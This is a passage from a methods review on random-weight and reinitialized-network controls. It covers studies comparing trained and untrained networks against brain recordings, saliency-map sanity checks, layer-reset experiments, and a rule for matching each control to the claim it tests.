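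Hadidi and colleagues are more cautious in the published paper than in the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), whose abstract attributed the theoretically interesting connections in these datasets largely to fragile methods and confounds. They now limit their conclusions to the three datasets and note that only one of 28 studies they reviewed on other data used shuffled splits. Feghhi and colleagues cite other groups that found untrained models predicting brain responses above chance. One of these studies, by Caucheteux and King, kept neighbouring brain measurements together, according to Nastase, so shuffling can't explain its result. Position and word rate might explain it, but the analysis of the three datasets can't establish that.

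*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and brain responses are specific to models trained on human language. This is evidence that the training material matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture explains most of the correlation.

### Explaining the random score before subtracting it

If a random network scores high, researchers might wrongly credit the architecture with brain-like processing when the network only passes on sentence length. They might also wrongly conclude that training adds little because the trained network scores only slightly higher.

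The second Pereira experiment illustrates the second mistake. Length and position alone reached an R² of 0.0314, and trained GPT2-XL reached 0.0371. If a random network passed on length and position perfectly, the trained network would score only 0.0057 higher. But when Feghhi and colleagues chose the best combination of features for each voxel, adding the trained network to length and position raised R² from 0.0333 to 0.0477, a gain of 0.0144. This gain is about two and a half times the simple difference because the trained network's score came partly from other properties of the sentences, which subtracting one total from the other hides.

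A better procedure is to put the suspected input properties into the regression first and then compare how much the trained and random networks each add. In the Pereira data, the random network added almost nothing and the trained one added a good deal. Most of that gain came from information about individual words, since fixed word vectors raised the explained share of the trained network's score to 81% and 90%. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Models predicted brain responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but neither word predictability nor the compression of information explained which layers predicted best. The researchers concluded that the match is weaker evidence of shared computation than many had assumed.

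Fixed word vectors also come from training, so this evidence supports learning in general more than learning in the transformer's layers. To test the layers, researchers could keep GPT2-XL's trained embeddings, randomize everything else, and include length and position in both regressions.

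## Untrained networks as models of primary visual cortex

Vision researchers have also reported that some random networks match brain activity about as well as trained ones. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons respond to local contrast and edges. The signals then pass through a series of areas to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where many neurons respond to whole objects.

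Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, compared inferotemporal cortex (IT) with two versions of AlexNet, using random weights, training with labels and training without labels. They measured representational similarity, which is high when images that evoke similar responses in the network also evoke similar responses in the brain. With random weights, one version matched IT better than it did after either kind of training, and better than the standard AlexNet trained with labels.

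*Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) instead measured how well a network's activations predict brain responses, as the studies of sound and language did. It tested dozens of wide random networks on recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional ones came "strikingly close" to classic pretrained networks. This is a weaker claim than Truzzi and Cusack's because the random networks did not outperform the pretrained ones.

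Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the brain area. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that sufficiently complex random networks do well only in early areas. For IT, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures on 62 object images. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than the untrained ones. Apart from Truzzi and Cusack's result, the evidence suggests that random networks are most likely to do well in early areas such as V1.

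### How representational similarity analysis works

The researcher shows the same images to the network and to a person, and records a pattern for each image, with one number per unit in the network and one per voxel in the brain. For each, she computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of images, which gives 258,840 distances for 720 images. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. This method requires no fitting, and the units don't need to correspond to the voxels.

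A common choice is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units. It is 0 for patterns of the same shape and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The calculation subtracts each pattern's mean across units, but not each unit's mean across images. The table shows four images and three units, first with every unit averaging zero across images and then with unit averages of 6, 2 and 4.

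| Image | Units with means of zero | Same units with means of 6, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 0 | 7, 1, 4 |
| B | −1, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 1, −2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| D | −1, −1, 2 | 5, 1, 6 |

In the first version, A and B are opposites, so their distance is 2, the maximum. C and D are also opposites, and the other four pairs have a distance of 1. In the second version, subtracting the pattern mean of 4 turns A into (3, −3, 0) and B into (1, −1, 0). These patterns are proportional, so their distance is 0. The distance between C and D is now 0.86, and the other four pairs have a distance of 0.24. The distances differ between the two versions even though every unit changes from image to image in exactly the same way in both.

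The Euclidean distance between A and B is 2.83 in both versions because subtracting one pattern from the other cancels the added means. The added means can change the correlation distance, however, and voxels with different average responses cause the same problem in the brain data.

### Calibrating the untrained network

In an August 2026 preprint, Leutenegger compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network. The trained versions had learned to classify 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the untrained versions were their initial checkpoints. He averaged each of the 32 first-layer channels over the image and compared the resulting patterns with V1 responses in THINGS, a set of fMRI recordings from three people looking at photographs of objects.

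With photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the untrained networks scored 0.053 and the trained ones 0.023, a difference of 0.030 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.042). Both scores are low, but the recordings are noisy. One person's V1 distances correlated with the average of the other two people's at only 0.051. A single brightness value per image scored 0.054, so brightness alone was enough to match V1 as well as the untrained networks did.

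Leutenegger concluded that missing normalization did not explain the advantage. The untrained networks still had their default batch normalization statistics, which could have produced it, so he calibrated them. With statistics computed at 224 pixels, the advantage was still 0.027 after calibration on images like those in the training set and 0.022 after calibration on THINGS photographs. It was positive in all five pairs of networks both times.

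That conclusion depends somewhat on the choice of calibration. Computing the statistics at 32 pixels lowered the untrained score by 0.019 and 0.014, leaving an advantage of only about 0.011 or 0.016. This is arguably the fairer match, because the trained networks' statistics also came from 32-pixel images. A researcher who tried only this version might have attributed half the effect or more to normalization.

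More accurate statistics didn't produce a better match to V1. Calibrating on the 720 test photographs gave almost exact statistics, but it was the worst of the eight variants. It lowered the untrained network's score by 0.030, on an earlier version of the score in which the network's advantage had been 0.043. The network with the default variance matched V1 best, even though that variance was wrong by a factor of seven in the first layer. Leutenegger had no explanation for this in August.

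### The average response of each voxel

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the advantage to average responses like the 6, 2 and 4 in the example. Some voxels give higher readings than others whatever the image. Researchers usually remove these differences by standardizing each voxel, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In August, Leutenegger had standardized each voxel over all of the experiment's 9,840 trials, but the responses to all 720 photographs came from a single scanning session. A voxel that read high throughout that session therefore kept a positive average over the photographs, even though its average over the whole experiment was zero.

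When he subtracted each voxel's session mean, the untrained network's advantage fell from 0.030 to 0.005. He then tested different ways of standardizing the voxels, using 100 further THINGS images and the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people each saw the same 515 photographs three times. Positive values in the table favour the untrained network.

| Standardization of voxels | THINGS, 720 images | THINGS, 100 images | NSD, 515 images |
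|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.078 | +0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.007 | −0.012 |

Standardizing over the whole experiment worked in the last two columns because those images were spread over many sessions, so the differences between sessions mostly averaged out. The NSD documentation recommends standardizing within sessions, and with that method the trained network was ahead. Before downloading the unstandardized NSD data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would be ahead on them, and it was in all eight people.

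Standardizing the network's units also cut the advantage in the unstandardized data, to 0.002 for the 720 THINGS images and −0.004 for NSD, so centring either the network's units or the data is enough to remove most of it.

Some algebra shows how a shared profile can take over the distances. Let gᵢ be the correlation between the pattern for image i and the average pattern. If whatever else is in the patterns for images i and j is unrelated, the correlation between them is gᵢgⱼ, so their distance is

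1 − gᵢgⱼ ≈ (1 − gᵢ) + (1 − gⱼ) when both are close to 1

Each image then contributes one number, which Leutenegger calls its amplitude. In the unstandardized NSD data, V1 distances correlated at 0.88 with distances computed from amplitudes alone. Standardizing within sessions reduced the correlation to 0.07. The equivalent correlation was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one.

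The untrained network's amplitudes correlated with V1's about as well as the trained network's did (0.189 against 0.187). But amplitude accounted for more of the untrained network's distances between images. The trained network's distances also reflected other differences between the images, which weakened its match to V1. When Leutenegger statistically removed the amplitude structure from both the brain and the network, the untrained network's advantage on NSD fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

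This probably also explains the puzzling calibration results. Calibration changes the mean and scale of each channel, and correlation distance is sensitive to both. In one THINGS participant, the uncalibrated network scored 0.047 higher than one calibrated at 32 pixels. With standardized units, the two differed by only 0.002.

### Predicting V1 with a regression

A ridge regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel and its score is a correlation across images. Adding 6 to every response of a voxel changes only the constant. Leutenegger had planned this analysis before the others. He averaged the first-layer activations over the whole image or within each cell of a grid, which keeps some spatial information. The trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets, whichever grid he used. The table gives the correlation between predicted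 and measured responses for a 4 by 4 grid (the median over reliable voxels, averaged over participants). The untrained THINGS score is calculated from the published difference.

| Predictor | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Brightness and local contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |

The last row replaces the network with the brightness and local contrast in each cell of the grid, which takes 32 numbers per image instead of the network's 512. These measurements predicted V1 better than every version of the network on every grid. Training helped the network predict V1, but there is no sign that the network learned anything about V1 that these measurements miss. Larger networks might do better, since this one was trained on only 8,000 tiny images.

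Training improved the network's match to the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, more consistently. The trained network matched this area better than the untrained one in all 36 versions of the similarity analysis that Leutenegger tried on THINGS, although the interval excluded zero in only 20. It also did better in all eight NSD participants, in a similar area that he defined for that dataset.

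### How strong the evidence is

Leutenegger, an independent researcher, wrote both preprints alone, and the second withdraws the main claim of the first. THINGS has only three participants. Two of them saw the photographs in the same order, and the third had regression scores close to zero. Leutenegger knew some of the THINGS regression results before he ran the main analysis.

He wrote down 88 predictions before running the relevant analyses, and 24 failed. He reports them all, which makes the work easier to judge, but he wrote many of the later ones after seeing earlier results, so they can't count as 88 independent tests. The prediction about unstandardized NSD data is the most convincing, because it concerned a second dataset with more people and could easily have failed.

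Some of the THINGS results remain unexplained. With Euclidean distance, the untrained network was ahead by 0.023 however he standardized the voxels, which a shared profile can't cause. NSD showed no such advantage. Many of the 36 versions of the analysis also disagreed with one another. Only 28 were mathematically distinct. In THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five of these, the trained one in nine, and neither in 14. In NSD with the recommended standardization, the trained network was clearly ahead in 13 and the untrained one in none. The evidence for the trained network in V1 therefore comes more from the regressions than from the similarity scores.

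### What this means for the earlier claims

The problem with averages doesn't affect Kazemian and colleagues' result, because they measured prediction. A regression normally accounts for the means of both units and voxels, so centring them would leave its score about the same.

The study also provides evidence that the convolutional design matters. ScienceBlog reports that prediction got worse when the researchers removed the ReLU or permuted the images' pixels. Wide random layers can help a regression by giving it more features, as Wieting and Kiela's sentence encoders did. But permuting pixels leaves the number of features unchanged, so width alone can't explain the score. Wang and Ponce's commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (2025), draws the modest conclusion that structure alone "can help to explain" the match.

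Leutenegger's regressions don't refute this, because his first layer had 32 channels and a much wider random network might have come closer to the trained one. But his brightness-and-contrast baseline raises the question of whether a random network that predicts early visual areas well is doing something specifically brain-like or just passing on local contrast. A drop in the score after permuting the pixels doesn't settle this, because permutation destroys local contrast along with everything else that depends on neighbouring pixels. Adding the baseline to the regression first, as with sentence length in the language studies, would separate the two possibilities.

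*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports a stronger result than Kazemian and colleagues. Its random-weight networks beat pretrained ones on both regression and representational similarity, so uncentred responses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the researchers had used brain data to find the architectures, through an evolutionary search for designs that matched the brain. An off-the-shelf pretrained network doesn't have that advantage. The result shows how much a well-chosen architecture can achieve, but not that training adds nothing to a given architecture.

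Truzzi and Cusack used representational similarity, so unequal means across units or voxels could in principle have affected their ranking. Leutenegger cites their study as background to his V1 result, but it concerned IT, where his own trained networks were slightly ahead of the untrained ones. Repeating Truzzi and Cusack's comparison after centring the units and voxels would show whether the untrained AlexNet keeps its lead.

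### Default and calibrated normalization in another field

A solar wind study provides a second comparison of default and calibrated statistics. Lee and March (2026), in *PISCES*, trained an autoencoder to reproduce 60-minute stretches of measurements such as magnetic field, speed and temperature. The network should reproduce ordinary solar wind well and unusual events badly, so a large error can serve as a warning. They evaluated it by average precision, which is higher when real events get the largest errors. Random scores would give about 0.12.

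| Network | Runs | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 11 | 0.306 |
| Untrained, default statistics | 4 | 0.337 |
| Untrained, calibrated statistics | 2 | 0.339 |

The untrained network did slightly better than the trained one, and calibration made almost no difference. The score again explained the result. In the two default runs that Lee and March checked, the untrained network's output was close to zero, with less than half a percent of the input's energy. The error was therefore nearly as large as the input, and unusual solar wind tends to have extreme values. Averaging the squared inputs without a network gave 0.341.

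The trained network had a different problem. Its skip connections carry detail from the early layers directly to the output, so it could partly copy the unusual events it was supposed to get wrong. When Lee and March weakened these connections, by an amount chosen on separate data, the trained network's average precision rose to 0.376, while the untrained network's stayed at 0.337. The original way of running the network had hidden the benefit of training.

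In both studies, calibration was worth checking because it ruled out an obvious difference between the networks, but it wasn't the main reason the untrained ones scored so well. This conclusion may not hold for deeper layers. Leutenegger's V1 comparison used only the first layer, where the default variance was wrong by a factor of seven. In the second and third layers, the factors were 37 and 202, so an uncalibrated control could behave very differently there.

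## Randomizing one layer at a time

The controls so far randomized a whole network, or everything except its input vectors. Layer-wise randomization changes one layer, or a growing set of layers, and leaves the rest trained. Researchers have used it to test whether a picture explaining a network's decision depends on what the network learned, and whether a particular layer matters to the network's performance. The main experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used image classifiers, but the same problems can arise in any partly random network.

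### Do attribution maps depend on the trained weights?

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an image for its part in the network's decision. Such a map might show that a network recognizes birds by the branches they sit on, but only if the map depends on what the network has learned. A simple edge detector can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using a network, so a convincing outline isn't evidence that a map has this dependence.

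Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several saliency methods on networks with randomized weights. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. In cascading randomization, they redrew the weights of the output layer and then of each block below it, working down in 17 steps until no trained weights were left. In independent randomization, they redrew one layer at a time and kept all the others trained. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original.

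They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and the fourth compared edge directions. The table summarizes the results of cascading randomization.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomization |
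|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's change | Looks similar, but the signs change |
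| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

Independent randomization gave similar results. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same whichever layer the researchers randomized. They concluded that the last two methods in the table fail the test and can't support tasks such as debugging a network.

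Whether GradCAM passes depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passed, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

### How the image shows through random weights

Gradient × input can keep the outline of a bird even when the gradient is random, because the pixel values are still in the product. For example, a handwritten digit is roughly an image in which a fifth of the pixels are 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying that image by two independent sets of random numbers centred on zero gives two maps that are zero outside the digit and random inside it. The expected rank correlation between the maps is 0 if the signs are kept, but about 0.98 if absolute values are taken, because both maps then rank every digit pixel above every background pixel. The unsigned maps would therefore look almost identical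 to a viewer, even though the two gradients are independent.

Architecture can have a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the surrounding nine units that are active. In a plain area, either all nine are active or none are, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs and edges show up even with a random filter.

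### Tasks on which a random network gives the right map

In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may too. The two maps could then match even if the method responds to the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines what the network learns, but it also determines which images the researchers use for the comparison. They propose averaging the difference between the trained map and the random map over several tasks t that could include the same image x:

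effect(x) = Σₜ [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)] × P(t | x)

They then designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell altered images from intact ones. In another, they placed two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet18 network reached about 77% accuracy. Its gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those from a random network highlighted both pictures, so guided backpropagation passed this test.

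This refutes the strong reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. But the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that the difference on the ordinary digit task is about zero. Someone debugging a digit classifier still gets a map that a random network would also produce. Averaging over tasks shows whether the method can respond to training, but finding out whether it did so on the task at hand requires the original test.

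### How much a faithful map should change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, started from a conflict between two tests. In one, they replaced the 30 patches that a map scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the map identifies the pixels that matter. They ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks.

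Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but they did worse than the gradient methods on cascading randomization. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each unit. Several members of the team had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but readers can check most of their argument without relying on their experiments.

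Their first point is that noise improves a method's score. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose the maps before and after randomization each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Ignoring C, the factor is 0.6. Now add independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map. The covariance stays at 0.6 but both variances rise to 2, so the factor falls to 0.3. The noisy method seems twice as sensitive to the weights, although the noise has nothing to do with them. A method that returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. In deep ReLU networks, gradients behave somewhat like noise, which may be part of the reason why the plain gradient did so well.

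Cascading randomization leaves the lower layers trained until it reaches them. Write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower, still trained part and g is the randomized part above it. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of calm water, f doesn't either, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should therefore give the water a score near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, by randomizing everything above layer 12. Plain areas such as a lake surface stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps under five different random draws.

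Large activations in φ also tend to remain important. Take two equally large groups of activations, where every value in the first is at least five times every value in the second, and combine them using random weights centred on zero. If the first group's contribution to the next unit is positive, the second group's is at least as large no more than about 6% of the time. The general bound is

P = 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

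where K is the ratio between the groups and γ is the square root of the second group's size divided by the first's. With K = 10 and equal groups, the bound falls to about 3%. The result covers a single unit, so it doesn't prove that the whole map keeps its shape, but the VGG-16 maps are consistent with it.

Skip connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the layer's output. When the team randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly related to the original ones, so a very different map would have misrepresented the network. The LRP map barely changed. The part that came through the skip connection was practically the same, and only the smaller part that came through the random layer changed.

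Adebayo and colleagues' basic requirement still holds. The map should change if randomizing the weights changes what the network does. But a larger change isn't necessarily better, because the right amount depends on how much the network's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and the part of the map that comes through skip connections. As they admit, this requires adjustments for each architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

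They also object that a partly random network is implausible, since nobody would use one. A second control in the 2018 study is less open to this objection. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained all the network's layers together until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, so it learned no valid relation between images and labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. This control supports a narrower conclusion because a network that memorizes random labels can still learn useful things about the images.

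### Passing for the wrong reason

A method can also pass because of its design. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) computes a gradient × input map for every label. It keeps a pixel in the chosen label's map only if that label's score there is positive and the highest among all labels, or negative and the lowest. It sets every other pixel to zero.

In a random network, no label has a systematic advantage. With 1,000 labels, the chosen one wins only a pixel or two in every thousand, so the map is nearly blank. Gupta and Arora got nearly blank maps when they randomized any single layer of VGG-19. They considered the trained network's maps comparable in quality to ordinary gradient × input maps. The method responds clearly to randomized weights, but passing the test doesn't show that its map of a trained network is more accurate.

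The network can affect the result as much as the method does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to networks that locate objects in photographs. They combined three detectors with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both, and rated each combination's sensitivity by eye out of 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5.

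Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, so the method has no negative values to remove and becomes the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern that raised SSIM even as the map shifted across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues identified both causes by examining the networks and the maps. These causes matter more than the exact scores, since the study used only 15 test images and ratings by eye. They show that a method can look too sensitive because of noise or too insensitive because of a repeated artifact.

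### Two ways to reset a layer

Skip connections also affect tests of whether a layer matters. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and saved their weights throughout training. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's weights from the initial checkpoint or with new weights drawn from the same starting distribution. They measured the error on test images with no further training.

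The contrast was sharpest in a plain network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights also severely reduced accuracy, but resetting any later layer had little effect. Zhang and colleagues called layers "ambient" if they could be reset with little harm and "critical" if they couldn't. In the journal version, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2022), they replaced "ambient" with "robust".

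Wider networks had more robust layers, and networks trained on the harder task of classifying small colour photographs (CIFAR10) had fewer. VGG networks also had critical lower layers and robust upper layers. In ResNets, which consist of several stages of blocks with skip connections, the critical layers were spread through the network.

The table gives the percentage of test images that ResNets misclassified. "One block reset" is the error after returning a single block to its initial weights, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two columns give the error of new networks trained with all those blocks either frozen at their random initial weights or left out.

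| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet101, CIFAR10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

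Resetting one block of ResNet152 on ImageNet raised the error by 0.7 points on average. In ResNet50, the average rise was 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so some blocks mattered much more than others.

Robust ResNet blocks, unlike the layers of the plain network, could also be given newly drawn random weights with little effect on performance. A block with a skip connection computes x + F(x), where F is the part with weights. If F(x) is small compared with x, the next block gets nearly the same input whatever the weights in F.

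The ResNets in the table had no batch normalization, which made them less accurate than usual. With batch normalization and a standard penalty on large weights, ResNet50's error on ImageNet was about 25%. The researchers still found clear differences between layers in networks trained this way.

### Why a fresh draw can overstate learning

A network can become accurate even if one layer never trains, because the layers above it can learn to use its particular random outputs. Resetting that layer to its initial weights doesn't affect accuracy, which is the correct result because the layer learned nothing. Replacing its weights with a fresh random draw gives the layers above outputs they weren't trained on, and accuracy may collapse. Someone who ran only the fresh draw might conclude that this layer held the most important thing the network had learned.

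The same happens to a smaller extent in layers that trained a little. Let W₀ be a layer's initial weights and W₀ + Δ its trained weights, where Δ is a tenth the size of W₀ and unrelated to it in direction. Resetting the layer removes Δ, so it moves the weights by 0.1 times the size of W₀. A fresh draw is nearly perpendicular to W₀, so it moves them by about

√(1 + 1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.42

times that size, or 14 times as far. It removes what the layer learned along with the random starting point to which the rest of the network had adapted.

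The reset therefore tests whether the network needs the changes that training made to this layer, given what the other layers learned. The fresh draw tests whether it needs this layer's specific weights, whether they came from initialization or training. The reset is the better control for a claim about what a layer learned, but it requires the initial checkpoint, which developers don't always publish.

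A harmless reset doesn't prove that the layer learned nothing, because several layers may share what was learned and make up for the loss of one. When Zhang and colleagues reset together all the layers that had each tolerated a reset alone, performance was poor. Performance held up better when they reset alternate layers, and in some networks they could reset about half the layers together this way.

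A robust layer can still contribute to the network's performance. On ImageNet, ResNet101 had an error of 36.03% with untrained blocks and 41.50% without those blocks, so the random blocks helped. In ResNet50 they hurt, with an error of 44.36% with the blocks and 41.50% without them. On CIFAR10, removing the blocks made little difference to any of the networks.

How far a layer's weights moved during training is also an unreliable guide to how much harm resetting them does. In the digit network, the two had no obvious relation. In VGG16, the layers that were robust to a reset had a smaller mean squared change in their weights, but some individual weights in the top layers changed a lot.

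### A random layer below trained layers

When accuracy collapses after a reset, the layer may have lost the information, or the trained layers above it, which stay fixed, may be unable to use its new output. This ambiguity didn't arise when researchers tested random blocks above Pythia's trained embeddings, because they fitted a new probe to each random network.

The simplest mismatch is in scale. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes max(0, 3h − 2), where h is the output of a first-layer unit and ranges from 0 to 2 in the trained network. If resetting the first layer kept h's pattern but shrank it to a tenth of its size, h would range from 0 to 0.2. Then 3h − 2 would always be negative, so the second unit would return zero for every image. Yet h would still distinguish the images as well as before, and multiplying it by ten would repair the network completely.

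Activation calibration can test for this. The researcher adjusts each channel of the randomized layer so that its activations have the same mean and standard deviation as in the trained network. If accuracy recovers, the damage came from scale or offset rather than lost information.

*The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) includes a similar step in a method for improving training. The method repeatedly resets the later layers of a network while keeping the early ones, rescales the weights of the early blocks, and inserts a normalization layer after them. According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), that layer has no trainable parameters and takes its mean and standard deviation from a batch of training data. Training continues after each reset, but the same kind of layer could calibrate a control.

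If accuracy doesn't return after calibration, the randomized layer may still contain information about the image classes, but in a form the upper layers can't use. This would happen, for example, if its units were in a different order from the one the upper layers were trained on. To test for this, the researcher can fit a new linear probe for the classes to the randomized layer and compare it with one fitted to the trained layer. If the new probe does about as well, the classes are still readable and accuracy fell because of the mismatch with the upper layers. If it does much worse, the randomized layer has either lost information about the classes or made it harder to read linearly.

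In Zhang and colleagues' digit network, overall weight scale can't explain why the network worked when a later layer was reset to its initial weights but failed when that layer was given fresh random draws. Both sets of weights came from the same distribution, so they had about the same overall scale. Calibration might still correct the offsets of individual units, but the more likely cause is that the upper layers had adapted to one particular random arrangement. In the first layer, both replacements did severe damage, so lost information, scale and arrangement all remain possible explanations.

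## Matching the control to the claim

Resetting a layer to its initial weights tests a different claim than giving it fresh random weights, so a researcher needs to decide exactly what she wants to claim about the layer before choosing between these controls.

### The matching rule

A researcher can choose a control more easily if she writes the claim as "this score is due to A rather than B", where A is the property she wants to credit and B is a rival explanation for the same score. The control should keep B and destroy A. If the control scores as high as the trained network, A wasn't needed to reach that score. If it scores clearly lower, B alone can't account for the whole score.

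The right control depends on which alternative explanation the claim rules out. "InferSent's sentence vectors are good because of its training" doesn't specify one, so it doesn't determine a control. If the alternative is that the vectors are good because of the word vectors, the control must keep the word vectors and randomize the encoder. If the alternative is the width of the output, the control needs a random encoder with the same number of outputs. One network may therefore need several controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some controls require no more than one extra pass of the data through the network, so running more than one is usually practical.

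Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a similar rule for experiments that edit a model's activations. The control should match the irrelevant properties as closely as possible and remove the identity of the variable under test, and researchers should report whatever remains unmatched. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model that uses a hint to choose its answer uses the hint again when it explains that answer. The hint was a sentence in the prompt claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, and it raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three language models.

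In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95, and editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matched geometry. But the random direction hadn't been fitted to anything, so it lacked more than the hint's identity. A direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled hint labels by the same procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which answer the hint had named, which couldn't have been learned from the geometry-matched control alone.

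A claim that fails its control may still be true, because the model could use the hint through some other route. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats such a claim as "not established". A pass can also be doubtful. In a fourth model, one result passed its control, but the edits being compared differed in size, which could also explain the result.

The table applies the rule to the earlier cases.

| Claim | Control | What it kept | What it could test | What it left open |
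|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on photographs produces number-selective units | New random weights | Architecture, images, selection test | Whether that many selective units require training | Whether the units detect number |
| Training a sentence encoder adds to its word vectors | Random encoder with the same word vectors | Word vectors, output width | Whether word vectors and a wide random layer are enough | Composition, if the task ignores word order |
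| Pythia's layers add geography to its embeddings | Random layers above trained embeddings | Trained embeddings | Whether embeddings passed through random layers are enough | Whether training put geography in the embeddings |
| Sparse autoencoder features reflect learned computation | Initial checkpoint and moment-matched redraws | Architecture, token identity | Whether high average scores require training | Whether trained and random features are alike |
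| Pretrained features help with medical images | Training from a moment-matched redraw | Architecture, weight scale | Whether scale alone gives the benefit | Which part of the arrangement helps |
| Training makes audio networks predict brain responses | Shuffled weights | Architecture, weight values | Whether the weight values are enough | The role of the spectrum |
| Untrained transformers process language as the brain does | Sentence length and position, with no network | Two simple input properties | Whether these properties are enough | Brain responses in other datasets |
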